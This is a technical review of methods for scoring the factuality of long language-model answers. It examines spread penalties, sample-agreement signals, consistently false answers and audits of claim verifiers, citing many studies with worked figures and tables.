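Ding states four theorems about VB-Score. Three of them concern expected success alone, and the fourth is wrong about the penalised score.

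The mistaken theorem is that the score always lies between 0 and 1. Its proof relies on the claim that the penalty never exceeds expected success when $\alpha$ is at most 2, which is false when expected success is small. With $E = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05. The experiment could not easily have exposed this error at the default weight, because covering one of three equally likely readings gives a score of 0.10. But Ding also tried weights of 0.75 and 1, where covering one reading gives scores of −0.02 and −0.14.

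The monotonicity theorem applies only to expected success, yet Ding concludes from it that improving a system's outputs "always increases the score". A system that covers nothing scores 0, but if it improves by covering a reading with a probability of 0.1, its score drops to −0.05.

The probabilities of the readings have to be estimated in practice, and by the stability theorem, small errors in them cause only small errors in expected success. The penalised score is much more sensitive to these errors near the top of the scale, where the square root is steep. If a system covers every reading and scores 1, and 1% of the probability then moves to a new reading that it misses, expected success falls by 0.01 but the score falls by 0.06.

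The last theorem concerns the number of repetitions, $B$. It limits the probability that the estimate of expected success is off by at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr(\text{error} \ge \delta) \le 2e^{-2B\delta^2}$$

For 20 repetitions and an error of 0.1, Ding gives the limit as 0.67, but this leaves out a factor of 2. The formula actually gives 1.34, and a limit above 1 rules nothing out. Bringing the limit down to 5% would take 185 repetitions. The real error may well be far smaller than this worst-case formula suggests. The main weakness is that each dataset has only ten questions, and more repetitions would not have helped with that.

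Expected success is still a reasonable measure of how well a system covers an ambiguous question. An evaluator can get most of the guarantees that Ding claims by setting $\alpha$ to zero.

### Rank changes in LegalEval-Q

*LegalEval-Q* is a larger exercise. It ranks 49 models by their answers to 60 Chinese legal questions. A trained scorer gives each answer up to 100 points for clarity, coherence and terminology, so the benchmark measures the quality of the writing, not whether the claims are true. Its adjusted score, which penalises spread over the 60 questions, can be rewritten as a subtraction with a correction:

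$$\frac{m^2}{m+s} = m - s + \frac{s^2}{m+s}$$

The last term is small for good models, so their scores are nearly equal to the average minus one standard deviation. The gap is larger at the bottom of the table, where a model with an average of 13.58 and a standard deviation of 12.99 gets 6.94 instead of 0.59.

The adjustment leaves the top three models in place and moves some others a long way:

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Adjusted score | Rank by average | Rank by adjusted score |
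|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 94.09 | 0.93 | 93.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Volces-Pro | 89.59 | 5.73 | 84.21 | 12 | 13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 89.07 | 4.99 | 84.34 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek | 81.99 | 12.98 | 70.79 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.59 | 14.49 | 66.36 | 26 | 34 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 74.56 | 7.75 | 67.54 | 34 | 32 |

*LegalEval-Q* cites ERNIE 4.5 overtaking Volces-Pro as a case where the adjustment captures stability. But the two models' averages differ by only 0.52 points, and with 60 questions each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so another set of questions could easily reverse the order.

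Qwen3-0.6B's answers scored four points higher than ChatGPT-4o's on average, yet with the penalty it ends up two places lower. That order could be right for a law firm that can't check every answer and fears the terrible ones, but it could be wrong for a lawyer who reads each draft and throws the bad ones away. The penalty changes the ranking, but the benchmark does not compare either ranking with what lawyers prefer, so it is unclear whether the change is an improvement.

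The scorer has a ceiling of about 96 points, and the best models average around 94. Their scores have little room to vary upward, so some of their apparent stability may come from the scale. A penalty on the standard deviation then rewards them twice, once for the high average and once for being close to the ceiling.

### Predicting precision from claim confidence

The most relevant experiment on claims, by Bouchard and colleagues, tested ways to estimate how much to trust a long answer. Five models answered 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about science and geography, then answered each prompt ten more times. The researchers scored the claims in the first answer without looking anything up. Their simplest and most reliable method gives a claim high confidence if the ten other answers also support it.

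They then combined the confidence scores for each answer and checked how closely the combined score tracked the answer's factual precision, measured against Wikipedia. Averaging worked best overall, reaching a correlation of 0.74 on biographies with the best confidence scores. Taking the minimum instead lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean and an average weighted by rank came close to plain averaging, but beat it in only about a fifth of the combinations of model and confidence method.

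The geometric mean result is probably the closest thing in print to a test of a spread penalty over claims, since the geometric mean acts like a mild variance penalty when the scores are close together. Using it usually didn't help. But confidence scores are often far apart, and then the geometric mean lowers the overall score much more than a mild variance penalty would.

A bigger limitation is the choice of target. Factual precision is itself an average over claims, so testing which rule best predicts it favoured the average. A stricter target, such as "contains no false claims", would not have worked with these data because almost every answer would have failed it. The answers had about 25 claims each, and about 72% of claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct. If errors were independent, only about 3 in 10,000 of those biographies would be free of errors. A useful target would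 have to measure how bad the errors were.

The minimum was also sensitive to noise in the individual scores. Even the best confidence scores ranked a true claim above a false one only 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Among 25 such scores, the lowest often belongs to a true claim. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that an isolated low score is weak evidence about an answer as a whole, but they still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses where missing one unsupported claim is worse than a false alarm.

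They also removed the doubtful claims and had a model rewrite the answer from the rest, which a penalty cannot do. Dropping the less confident half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 0.72 to about 0.90. A spread penalty uses the same scores but discards the information about which claims are the problem. However, the shortened answer sounds more certain, and readers may trust its remaining errors more.

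### Ranking mathematical solutions by their steps

In mathematics, a single bad step can ruin a solution, so one would expect the minimum or the product of the step scores to do better than the mean.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these rules as part of a study of selective answering, where a system either gives an answer or abstains. They had 2,331 answers to competition problems, of which 99 were wrong. Two existing models scored the steps of each solution. One was a process reward model, which is a model trained to judge reasoning step by step, from the Qwen family, and the other was a similar model called Math-Shepherd. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing:

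| Rule for combining step scores | Qwen process reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.886 | 0.816 |
| Product | 0.875 | 0.763 |
| Minimum | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| Last step only | 0.757 | 0.811 |

The mean came first for both models. A likely reason is that the step scores are unreliable and averaging cancels some of the noise. The minimum also creates many ties. Math-Shepherd's minimum took only 57 different values across all the answers, compared with 1,786 for its mean.

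The margins are small, however. The mean beat the product by 0.011 for the Qwen model. There were only 99 wrong answers to distinguish the rules, and they were not independent because the five models that wrote the answers tended to fail on the same problems.

The best rule for ranking was not always the best for deciding when to abstain. Lee and colleagues used a statistical test on held-out data to choose a cut-off that would keep errors to no more than 1.5% of the answers given. With the Qwen model, the mean let the system answer the most questions, 67% on average over 15 ways of splitting the data. With Math-Shepherd, the last step did best but averaged only 8%, because a cut-off passed the test in only two of the 15 splits. An evaluator who intends to apply a cut-off to a factuality score should therefore compare aggregation rules at that cut-off rather than by their overall ranking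 performance.

None of these rules penalises spread. Reasoning steps also differ from factual claims, because a wrong step usually causes errors in later steps, whereas a wrong birth year doesn't make a list of publications wrong. The comparison still suggests that rules sensitive to a few low scores need a very good scorer.

Both step-scoring models did worse than the simpler check of solving the problem again and seeing whether the answers agreed. Summed over the splits, Lee and colleagues' method, which builds on this check, accepted about 10,500 answers, of which 44 were wrong. The Qwen model accepted the same number, of which 97 were wrong. A fresh solution agreed with a correct answer 80% of the time and with a wrong one only 9% of the time. On Minerva, a second mathematics benchmark, the rates were 84% and 44%, so agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness.

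### Disagreement between samples as a warning sign

Spread over repeated samples can thus carry information about truth. *Embedding Trust* (Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner, 2026) makes the best case for this in long answers. Its idea is that answers will be much the same each time on a subject the model has learned well, but will differ in their details when the model is making things up.

They measure this with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The researchers sample $N$ answers to one prompt, embed each one, and put the cosine similarity of every pair in a table. Cosine similarity is 1 for answers that point the same way and 0 for answers at right angles. They divide the table by $N$, compute its eigenvalues $q_1, \dots, q_N$, which add up to 1, and take their entropy:

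$$I = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

$I$ is called the semantic isotropy score. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and $I$ is 0.47. $I$ would be 0 if the answers pointed the same way and 1 if they were at right angles.

To test it, they had three models write ten answers of about 500 words on each of 182 people, and measured how much of the variation in average factuality between people the score explained. A value of 1 would mean that it explained everything. They tried 13 embedding models and compared the results with several earlier methods, the strongest of which was LUQ, which checks whether the sampled answers support each other's statements. With FActScore as the measure of factuality, the results were:

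| Model that wrote the answers | Isotropy, range over 13 embedding models | LUQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.38 to 0.61 | 0.19 |

These figures are impressive for a method that works without using a source. It is also fast, scoring 20 answers in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 minutes for LUQ. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose it as a first pass for choosing which prompts need claim-by-claim checking, which seems the right use for it.

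The signal is less dependable than the table suggests. When the researchers measured factuality with their own Segment-Score method, the best result for Llama's biographies fell from 0.75 to 0.50. On topics from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the best result for GPT-4.1 Mini was 0.14, and ten of the 13 embedding models explained 3% of the variation or less. The earlier methods did no better there. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 Mini writes so uniformly that its answers look alike even when their facts differ. The paper also states that the score gives no information about errors that a model repeats in every sample. A confidently repeated falsehood has low isotropy, just as a uniformly false answer has low spread over its claims.

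This success lends little support to penalising spread over claims, because the same reasoning doesn't apply. Ten answers to one prompt all try to describe the same facts, so if they disagree, at least some are wrong. But the claims within one answer describe different facts. If a verifier gives 0.9 to Ada Lindqvist's birthplace and 0.2 to her birth year, the difference adds no evidence against the birthplace.

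The two methods also use spread differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues fit a line to the data to find how much a given amount of spread should lower the factuality estimate, whereas the designer of a spread penalty picks its weight in advance.

### What a direct test would need

The same approach could supply a weight for claims. Suppose experts rate a large set of long answers for how useful or how misleading they are. For each answer, the evaluator also has the average $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the claims' support scores, and fits

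$$\text{rating} = a + bm - cs$$

The penalty weight that best matches the experts is then $c/b$. If it is near zero, the plain average is enough. It could also be negative, which would mean that experts prefer uneven answers, perhaps because a few clearly bad claims are easier to deal with than some doubt about every claim.

This only works with graded support scores, since with yes-or-no verdicts $m$ fixes $s$.

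The ratings must also come from outside the scoring procedure. If the target is the share of supported claims, as in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, the average will tend to match it best, whatever readers think of the answers. Pharmacists could instead estimate the harm a patient might suffer from following an answer about paracetamol.

Answers collected from current models would probably include few that are false throughout, so the experimenter would have to make some, because a spread penalty is most likely to fail on them. The falsification technique of Wanner and colleagues could produce versions with one, half or all of the claims falsified. Where only one claim is falsified, it should be the maximum dose in some versions and the year of first sale in others. If experts react to the dose but not to the year, importance weights would work better than any measure of spread.

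Tests should also compare the penalty with stronger alternatives than the plain average, such as an average with a deduction for shortfall below a fixed standard, or a count of major errors. Beating the plain average means little if one of these does better. The experimenter would choose $\lambda$ on one set of questions and test it on another, because a weight tuned on the test questions will nearly always look useful.

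The cleanest comparison would use pairs of answers with equal average scores but different spreads. At 5% significance and 80% power, an experiment needs about 200 independent pairs to detect that experts prefer the more even answer if they choose it 60% of the time, and about 800 if they choose it 55%. The experimenter would then need to rescore the same answers with a second verifier, because the right weight for the spread penalty depends on how extreme a verifier's scores are.

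## Observations of answers that are consistent and false

Models produce uniformly false answers without being asked to, although an experimenter would have to write some to test a spread penalty directly. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes one from Llama 3.3 70B. When asked about Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs cars, the model wrote about an Irish architect with his own firm, a landmark tower and two named awards. All 11 claims were false, so a spread penalty would deduct nothing.

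The biography was also consistent with other answers to the same prompt. Fan and colleagues sampled five answers, and three said Byrne was an architect. Most of the published evidence concerns this kind of agreement between answers. A spread penalty compares only the claims within one answer, so that evidence applies to it only indirectly.

### Questioning a model about its own biography

A model chooses each word in light of the text before it. Once "architect" is on the page, an architect's career is the most plausible continuation, and the answer rarely contradicts itself. Fan and colleagues' method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, takes each claim out of that context:

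1. The model answers the prompt five times and splits the answers into claims.
2. For each claim, it counts the share of the five answers that support it.
3. It turns the claim into up to three short questions, and answers each one several times without seeing the biography.
4. It estimates how far those answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction.
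5. Low faithfulness also counts against later claims, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with distance.

When the researchers had Llama answer a separate question about Byrne's profession, it said "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice, so the first claim's faithfulness was only 0.17. The model's estimates of contradiction look noisy, though, because it rated even the answer "architect" as 50% contradictory. The method also had trouble with one of the invented awards, giving it a faithfulness of 0.72. When asked which awards Byrne had won, the model named different ones, but these answers hardly contradicted the claim because a person can win several awards.

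Checking for agreement between samples would have caught that award, because none of the other four answers mentioned it. The same was true of six of the 11 claims, including the firm and the tower. The samples shared the false premise, but the details built on it mostly varied.

Across six models, Fan and colleagues measured how often a true claim got more confidence than a false one. On biographies of 50 people, the average was 0.864 for their method and 0.833 for sample agreement alone. On 50 general topics it was 0.740 against 0.723. These are modest gains for about 47% more computation than an earlier method based on sample agreement. (The published formula would also give a claim that no sample supports an uncertainty of zero, which contradicts the worked example, so the code presumably does something else.)

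They also tested whether the order of the claims matters. If a model invents details to fit what it has already written, contradictions with earlier claims should be more informative than contradictions with later ones. Using later claims instead lowered the average on biographies to 0.846, so order does seem to matter, but about two fifths of the gain over sample agreement remained.

Fan and colleagues report that faithfulness varied more within biographies than within answers on general topics, which suggests that models often mix accurate claims with invented ones. They do not count how many biographies were false throughout.

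### Errors come in runs

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) come closer to counting answers that are consistent and false in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They took 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed, and had a model write five factual questions on each. Sixteen small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the questions one at a time and then all five together in one long answer.

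In the long answers, a fact was right 45% of the time when the previous fact was right, and 30% when the previous fact was wrong. The rate was 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. Accuracy also declined with position, from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth, although the later questions may have been harder.

A rough estimate from these figures is that all five facts were wrong in about 7% of answers, if errors were independent and accuracy fell evenly with position. Accounting for the runs and interpolating the missing steps raises the estimate to about 12%. That is common enough to matter, but the models were small, half the topics were obscure, and an answer with 25 claims would be false throughout much less often than one with five.

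The runs of errors do not show that one error causes the next. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues pooled their results over models and topics, and a model with no information about a topic will get all five facts wrong even if no error influences another. The cause and order of the errors do not affect a spread penalty, and runs weaken it only when they fill whole answers.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a much smaller study, found the same clustering in answers based on documents that the user supplies. Of its 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations, and Gemini's four faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each. Six of Gemini's ten answers had none, whereas only about two would have had none if the 16 hallucinations had been distributed at random.

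*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers, provides contrary evidence. Only 22% of the 1,789 answers with a hallucination had more than one marked error. But the annotators marked stretches of text, some of them long, so one marked error could contain several false claims.

### Spreading errors and exhausted knowledge

Most of this evidence fits two explanations. An early error may lead the model to invent more, or the model may run out of things it knows. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations using GPT-4o. When they asked for longer biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

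They found little sign of spreading errors. Their first test measured whether an unsupported fact makes the next one more likely to be unsupported. With $x_t = 1$ for an unsupported fact and 0 for a supported one, the correlation between neighbours in an answer with $N$ facts is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+1}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

The correlation between adjacent facts, $r_1$, averaged about 0.1, and the correlation between facts further apart was close to zero. However, like a spread penalty, the formula for $r_1$ measures each fact against the answer's own average $\bar{x}$, so it cannot identify a uniformly false answer. For such an answer, both sums in the formula are zero and $r_1$ is undefined. The test can therefore detect errors only when they cluster in part of an answer.

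In the second test, Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. The rest was about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. This is good evidence that a wrong detail need not make what follows less accurate. But in their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and little else in an actor's biography depends on that. The experiment would be more relevant to the Rory Byrne case if the false sentence had given Ford a different profession.

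The evidence that models run out of reliable facts is more direct. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. The split answers were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more precise over the same material overall, presumably because the model could stop writing about each part before it ran out of reliable facts. Length by itself did little to reduce precision. A section on someone's career stayed about 92.5% precise whether 100 or 400 words of other text came before it.

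A spread penalty behaves differently under the two explanations. Exhaustion produces answers that mix true and false claims, so the penalty exaggerates the effect of length. Subtracting half the standard deviation turns the drop from 94.5% to 90.5% into a drop from 0.83 to 0.76. A false premise that spreads can produce an answer with hardly any true claims, and the penalty then shrinks towards zero.

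*From Architecture to Output* (2026) changed the first false fact in answers where other errors had followed it. Replacing it with the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different false fact helped about as much. Nearly all of the original answers contained later errors, so almost any fresh continuation would probably have contained fewer. The experiment shows that later errors depend on the preceding text, but not that correcting the first error is what prevents them.

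### The same wrong answer every time

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tried to separate these fixed errors from random ones. They gave 16 older models multiple-choice questions under many equivalent prompts, for example with the options or worked examples reordered. Individual answers often changed while overall accuracy barely did, so steady accuracy could easily be mistaken for reliability. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer on 61% of the questions while its accuracy stayed close to 35%. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate but changed its answer on only 31%.

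TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, showed the opposite pattern, in which most errors stayed the same across prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept saying that Rosa Parks was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. In the published figures, the model gave the same answer under all 50 prompts to about 83% of the questions, but its accuracy was 39%. Even if every correct answer had been consistent, fewer than half of the consistent answers would have been right.

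Some of the consistent errors are debatable. One answer counted as wrong for listing Enrico Fermi, who became a US citizen, among American winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. One medical question referred to an image that the model never received. Such faults make consistent error look more common than it is, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern on TruthfulQA.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four ways of detecting hallucinations without outside evidence, and concluded that these detect consistency rather than correctness. Their results are slightly more favourable to the methods than that conclusion suggests. None of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA, but three of the four did on Med-HALT and a Wikipedia benchmark. This is what one would expect if the methods work where wrong answers are mostly guesses and fail where the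 model has learned a falsehood.

Letting the models search Wikipedia made more of their answers consistently correct, but it also turned some consistent errors into random ones. Different wordings of a question retrieved different documents, so the models corrected these errors only some of the time. That instability can be an improvement for an evaluator, because variation between answers is a sign of possible error.

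### When consistency means very little

Results on free-form questions are similar. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but up to 48% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting results.

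The link between consistency and accuracy depended on the benchmark. Here are three of the models on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems:

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: conflicting sets | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: conflicting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 30% | 94% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 4% | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 8% | 63% | 48% |

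On the mathematics problems, the more accurate models were also more consistent. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was by far the most accurate of the three but the least consistent. Llama 3.1 8B was consistent mainly because it declined to answer, which it did 95% of the time on a subset of the questions.

In the SimpleQA figures, a model that gave a different false answer to every paraphrase would also count as perfectly consistent, because Faghih and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted and looked for conflicts between these labels. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues similarly compared correctness when they studied short and long answers. Their models' two answers matched in correctness 73% to 78% of the time, but a match could mean two different mistakes. For every model, both answers were wrong more often than both were right. Where the gap was largest, both were wrong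 for roughly 63% of the facts and both right for roughly 12%.

A majority vote over paraphrases did not reliably help either. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% with the vote, while GPT-4o's fell from 19.8% to 16.3%. Voting removes occasional errors, but it also removes correct answers to questions the model usually gets wrong.

The starkest case is in *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026). Riasat gave three models a table of statistical results for genes and asked them to select genes by stated rules, so an ordinary program could compute the correct list. Each model did each task ten times. Riasat compared lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

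When asked to pick 20 borderline genes, each of the three models gave the same list in all ten runs. Measured against the correct list, Gemini 3 scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00, so consistency did not indicate which model was right.

The zero can mean either an empty list or a list of wrong genes. Claude also scored zero on the simplest task, which only required applying a cut-off, and in another task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. A failure this complete may reflect how the table reached the model more than the model's judgement. The study also used only one dataset. Still, whatever the cause, a user who saw the same list ten times would have had no warning that it was wrong.

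Stability and correctness may still be related. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared the two for seven models that had to identify the rules and conditions in a prompt. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the measure of correctness. Without the least stable model, which was also the least accurate, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.77 and was no longer statistically significant on any measure. Sarkar concludes only that the two rankings differ, which is fair, but with six models only a very strong correlation would be significant, and the remaining correlations were all positive. More stable models may well tend to be more accurate, but with too many exceptions to choose between two models on that basis. For instance, the huge Mistral Large 3 was slightly more stable than the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 but found 84% of the marked items, while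 Ministral 3 found 94%.

### What agreement can and cannot establish

A simple model shows why agreement is strong evidence in one setting and weak in another. Suppose a language model always gives the right answer to a share $a$ of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to a share $b$. It guesses on the rest. With enough samples, the guesses stop agreeing, and the probability that a unanimous answer is true approaches

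$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.05, unanimous answers are right 92% of the time. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.6, they are right 25% of the time. More samples can't improve these figures, because sampling reveals guesses but not fixed errors.

Agreement is useful where a model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. Even within mathematics, its usefulness differed greatly between the two benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used. An evaluator can measure how useful agreement is by checking a few hundred answers against a trusted source. They should do this for each kind of question, since a result from arithmetic may not hold for popular misconceptions.

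Agreement between claims within a single answer is even weaker evidence that they are true. A contradiction shows that at least one claim is false, but the absence of contradictions means little when the model wrote each claim to fit the ones before it. Asking about a claim separately, as Fan and colleagues do, removes the influence of the surrounding text, which is enough to expose a premise the model adopted by chance. It would not expose the error about Rosa Parks, because the model gives the same wrong answer when asked directly. Catching that error takes evidence from outside the model, and a verifier that has learned the same popular story could still miss it.

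## Audits of claim extraction and verification

A spread penalty depends on the verifier's verdicts, some of which are wrong. An answer can look uneven because its claims differ in quality or because the verifier misjudged a few of them. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how often extractors and verifiers make mistakes. None tested a spread penalty, so the effects on spread in this section are calculated from the published error rates.

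With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is precision, and it peaks when $P$ is one half. An error therefore raises the variance if it moves precision towards one half, and lowers it if it moves precision away. Suppose a verifier misses the evidence for one claim in a ten-claim answer. If all ten claims are true, the variance rises from 0 to 0.09, and the penalty comes entirely from the verifier's error. If that claim was the only true one, the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.

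### Scoring the same answers again

Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring procedure twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A single changed word makes two lists differ, so this figure doesn't show how far the scores moved. In another check, they scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and its average F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −2 to +5. That range includes the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for one of the training methods.

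Scores can also agree when the claims behind them differ. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast scorer trained to imitate VeriScore. The two tools' scores for individual answers correlated at 0.80, but the fast scorer listed the same claim with the same verdict only 66% of the time. It gave a different verdict on 18% of the claims and left out 15%. Differences in opposite directions cancel in the average, and therefore also in a variance penalty based on yes-or-no verdicts, but not in one based on graded support scores.

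Changing the evidence source had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with Wikipedia, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and two of the trained models moved from below it to above it in the ranking. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

The variance is 0.23 for an answer with a precision of 0.35 and 0.12 at a precision of 0.14, so the poorer evidence would have cut the penalty by about half. For a good answer, poorer evidence can increase the penalty. If the web supported 90% of its claims and Wikipedia supported 40% of those, checking against Wikipedia instead of the web would lower its precision from 0.90 to 0.36 and raise its variance from 0.09 to 0.23.

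Counting answers without claims as zeros moved FAITH's precision even more, but such answers have no spread to penalise.

### How often VeriScore's verdicts are right

Two researchers from the same study separately labelled 300 claims using web search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Where they gave a claim the same label, VeriScore agreed with them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The human labels are noisy too, since the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims.

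These figures allow a rough estimate of how much spread the verifier itself produces. Let $p$ be the share of an answer's claims that really have support, $e$ the share of those that the verifier rejects, and $f$ the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the verdicts in a long answer into

$$p(1-p)(1-e-f)^2 \;+\; p\,e(1-e) + (1-p)f(1-f)$$

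The first term comes from real differences between the claims, and the other two come from the verifier's mistakes. Here is the split for answers at the untrained model's average precision, assuming that the 97% and 65% apply to them:

| | Biographies | General factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Precision with correct verdicts | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Measured variance | 0.23 | 0.24 |
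| – from real differences | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| – from verifier mistakes | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Variance with correct verdicts | 0.25 | 0.20 |

By this estimate, verifier mistakes account for more than half of the measured variance. For biographies, the penalty would still be about the right size, but only by coincidence, because variance changes little when precision is near one half. The average would be 0.22 too low. The estimate is crude because the two rates pool claims from six models and both sets of prompts, and exclude claims on which the researchers disagreed.

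### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A verifier can reject a true claim because the search failed or because it misread what the search found. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these causes using 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets. They first made the search easy by limiting it to small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected. The system still labelled 34 claims that had a definite answer "not enough information", and in 33 of those cases it had all the evidence it needed. The language model abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but a program that checked its reply for consistency overruled it.

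One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted this, but gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the system search repeatedly did not recover the loss. Both kinds of failure give a true claim a score of 0 instead of 1, which raises the variance of the scores in a mostly true answer.

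### Half of the flags in a cardiology audit

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked every claim that a verifier had flagged as wrong. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European cardiology guidelines from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. They did this three times with each of four ways of retrieving the passages. The verifier flagged 606 claims on its first pass, counting a claim again each time it came up:

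- 284 were hallucinations, meaning that they contradicted the guidelines.
- 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong.
- 50 were correct according to another source, and the guidelines did not directly contradict them.
- 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

So nearly two in five of the flags were clear mistakes. If the score subtracts half the standard deviation, one such mistake lowers the score of an entirely true eight-claim answer from 1 to 0.71.

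The accepted claims were much more reliable. Based on a physician's review of 100 of them without seeing the verdicts, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. VeriScore's errors were skewed in the same direction. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) also found that excessive caution caused 41% of a verifier's errors on scientific claims, though in mathematics the most common cause was bad arithmetic. If a verifier is overcautious, part of the penalty on a good answer is likely to be undeserved.

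The 37 version mismatches could have the opposite effect. If an answer followed an older guideline throughout and the verifier had only the new one, every claim on which the two differ would fail. If the answer contained only such claims, its claim scores would have no variance.

A claim was more likely to be a real hallucination if the verifier flagged it under all four retrieval methods. The 606 flags came from 160 distinct claims:

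| Retrieval methods under which the claim was flagged | Distinct claims | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26% |
| 2 | 35 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% |
| 4 | 55 | 56% |

Even a unanimous flag was therefore correct only slightly more than half the time. All four methods used the same verifier and guidelines, so their agreement mostly rules out bad luck in retrieval.

### Research reports that experts struggle to label

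The human labels in these audits may be unreliable for harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level training label claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers included 143 hidden test claims with known answers, and had planted errors in 120 of them. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. Labelling every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

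Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds in which the specialists reviewed verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI agents. Judging a specific argument seems easier than searching the literature alone. But on about 11% of the hidden claims, the specialist and the agent had made the same mistake, and the specialist corrected none of these errors.

Huang and colleagues then tested automatic verifiers on 621 claims from the reports. The verifiers included GPT-Researcher, a research agent, and DeepFact-Eval, the team's own agent, which reads whole documents instead of search snippets. The next table treats the 621 claims as one long answer and gives each verifier's precision, calculated from its published accuracy and error rates.

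| Source of the verdicts | Precision | Standard deviation | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
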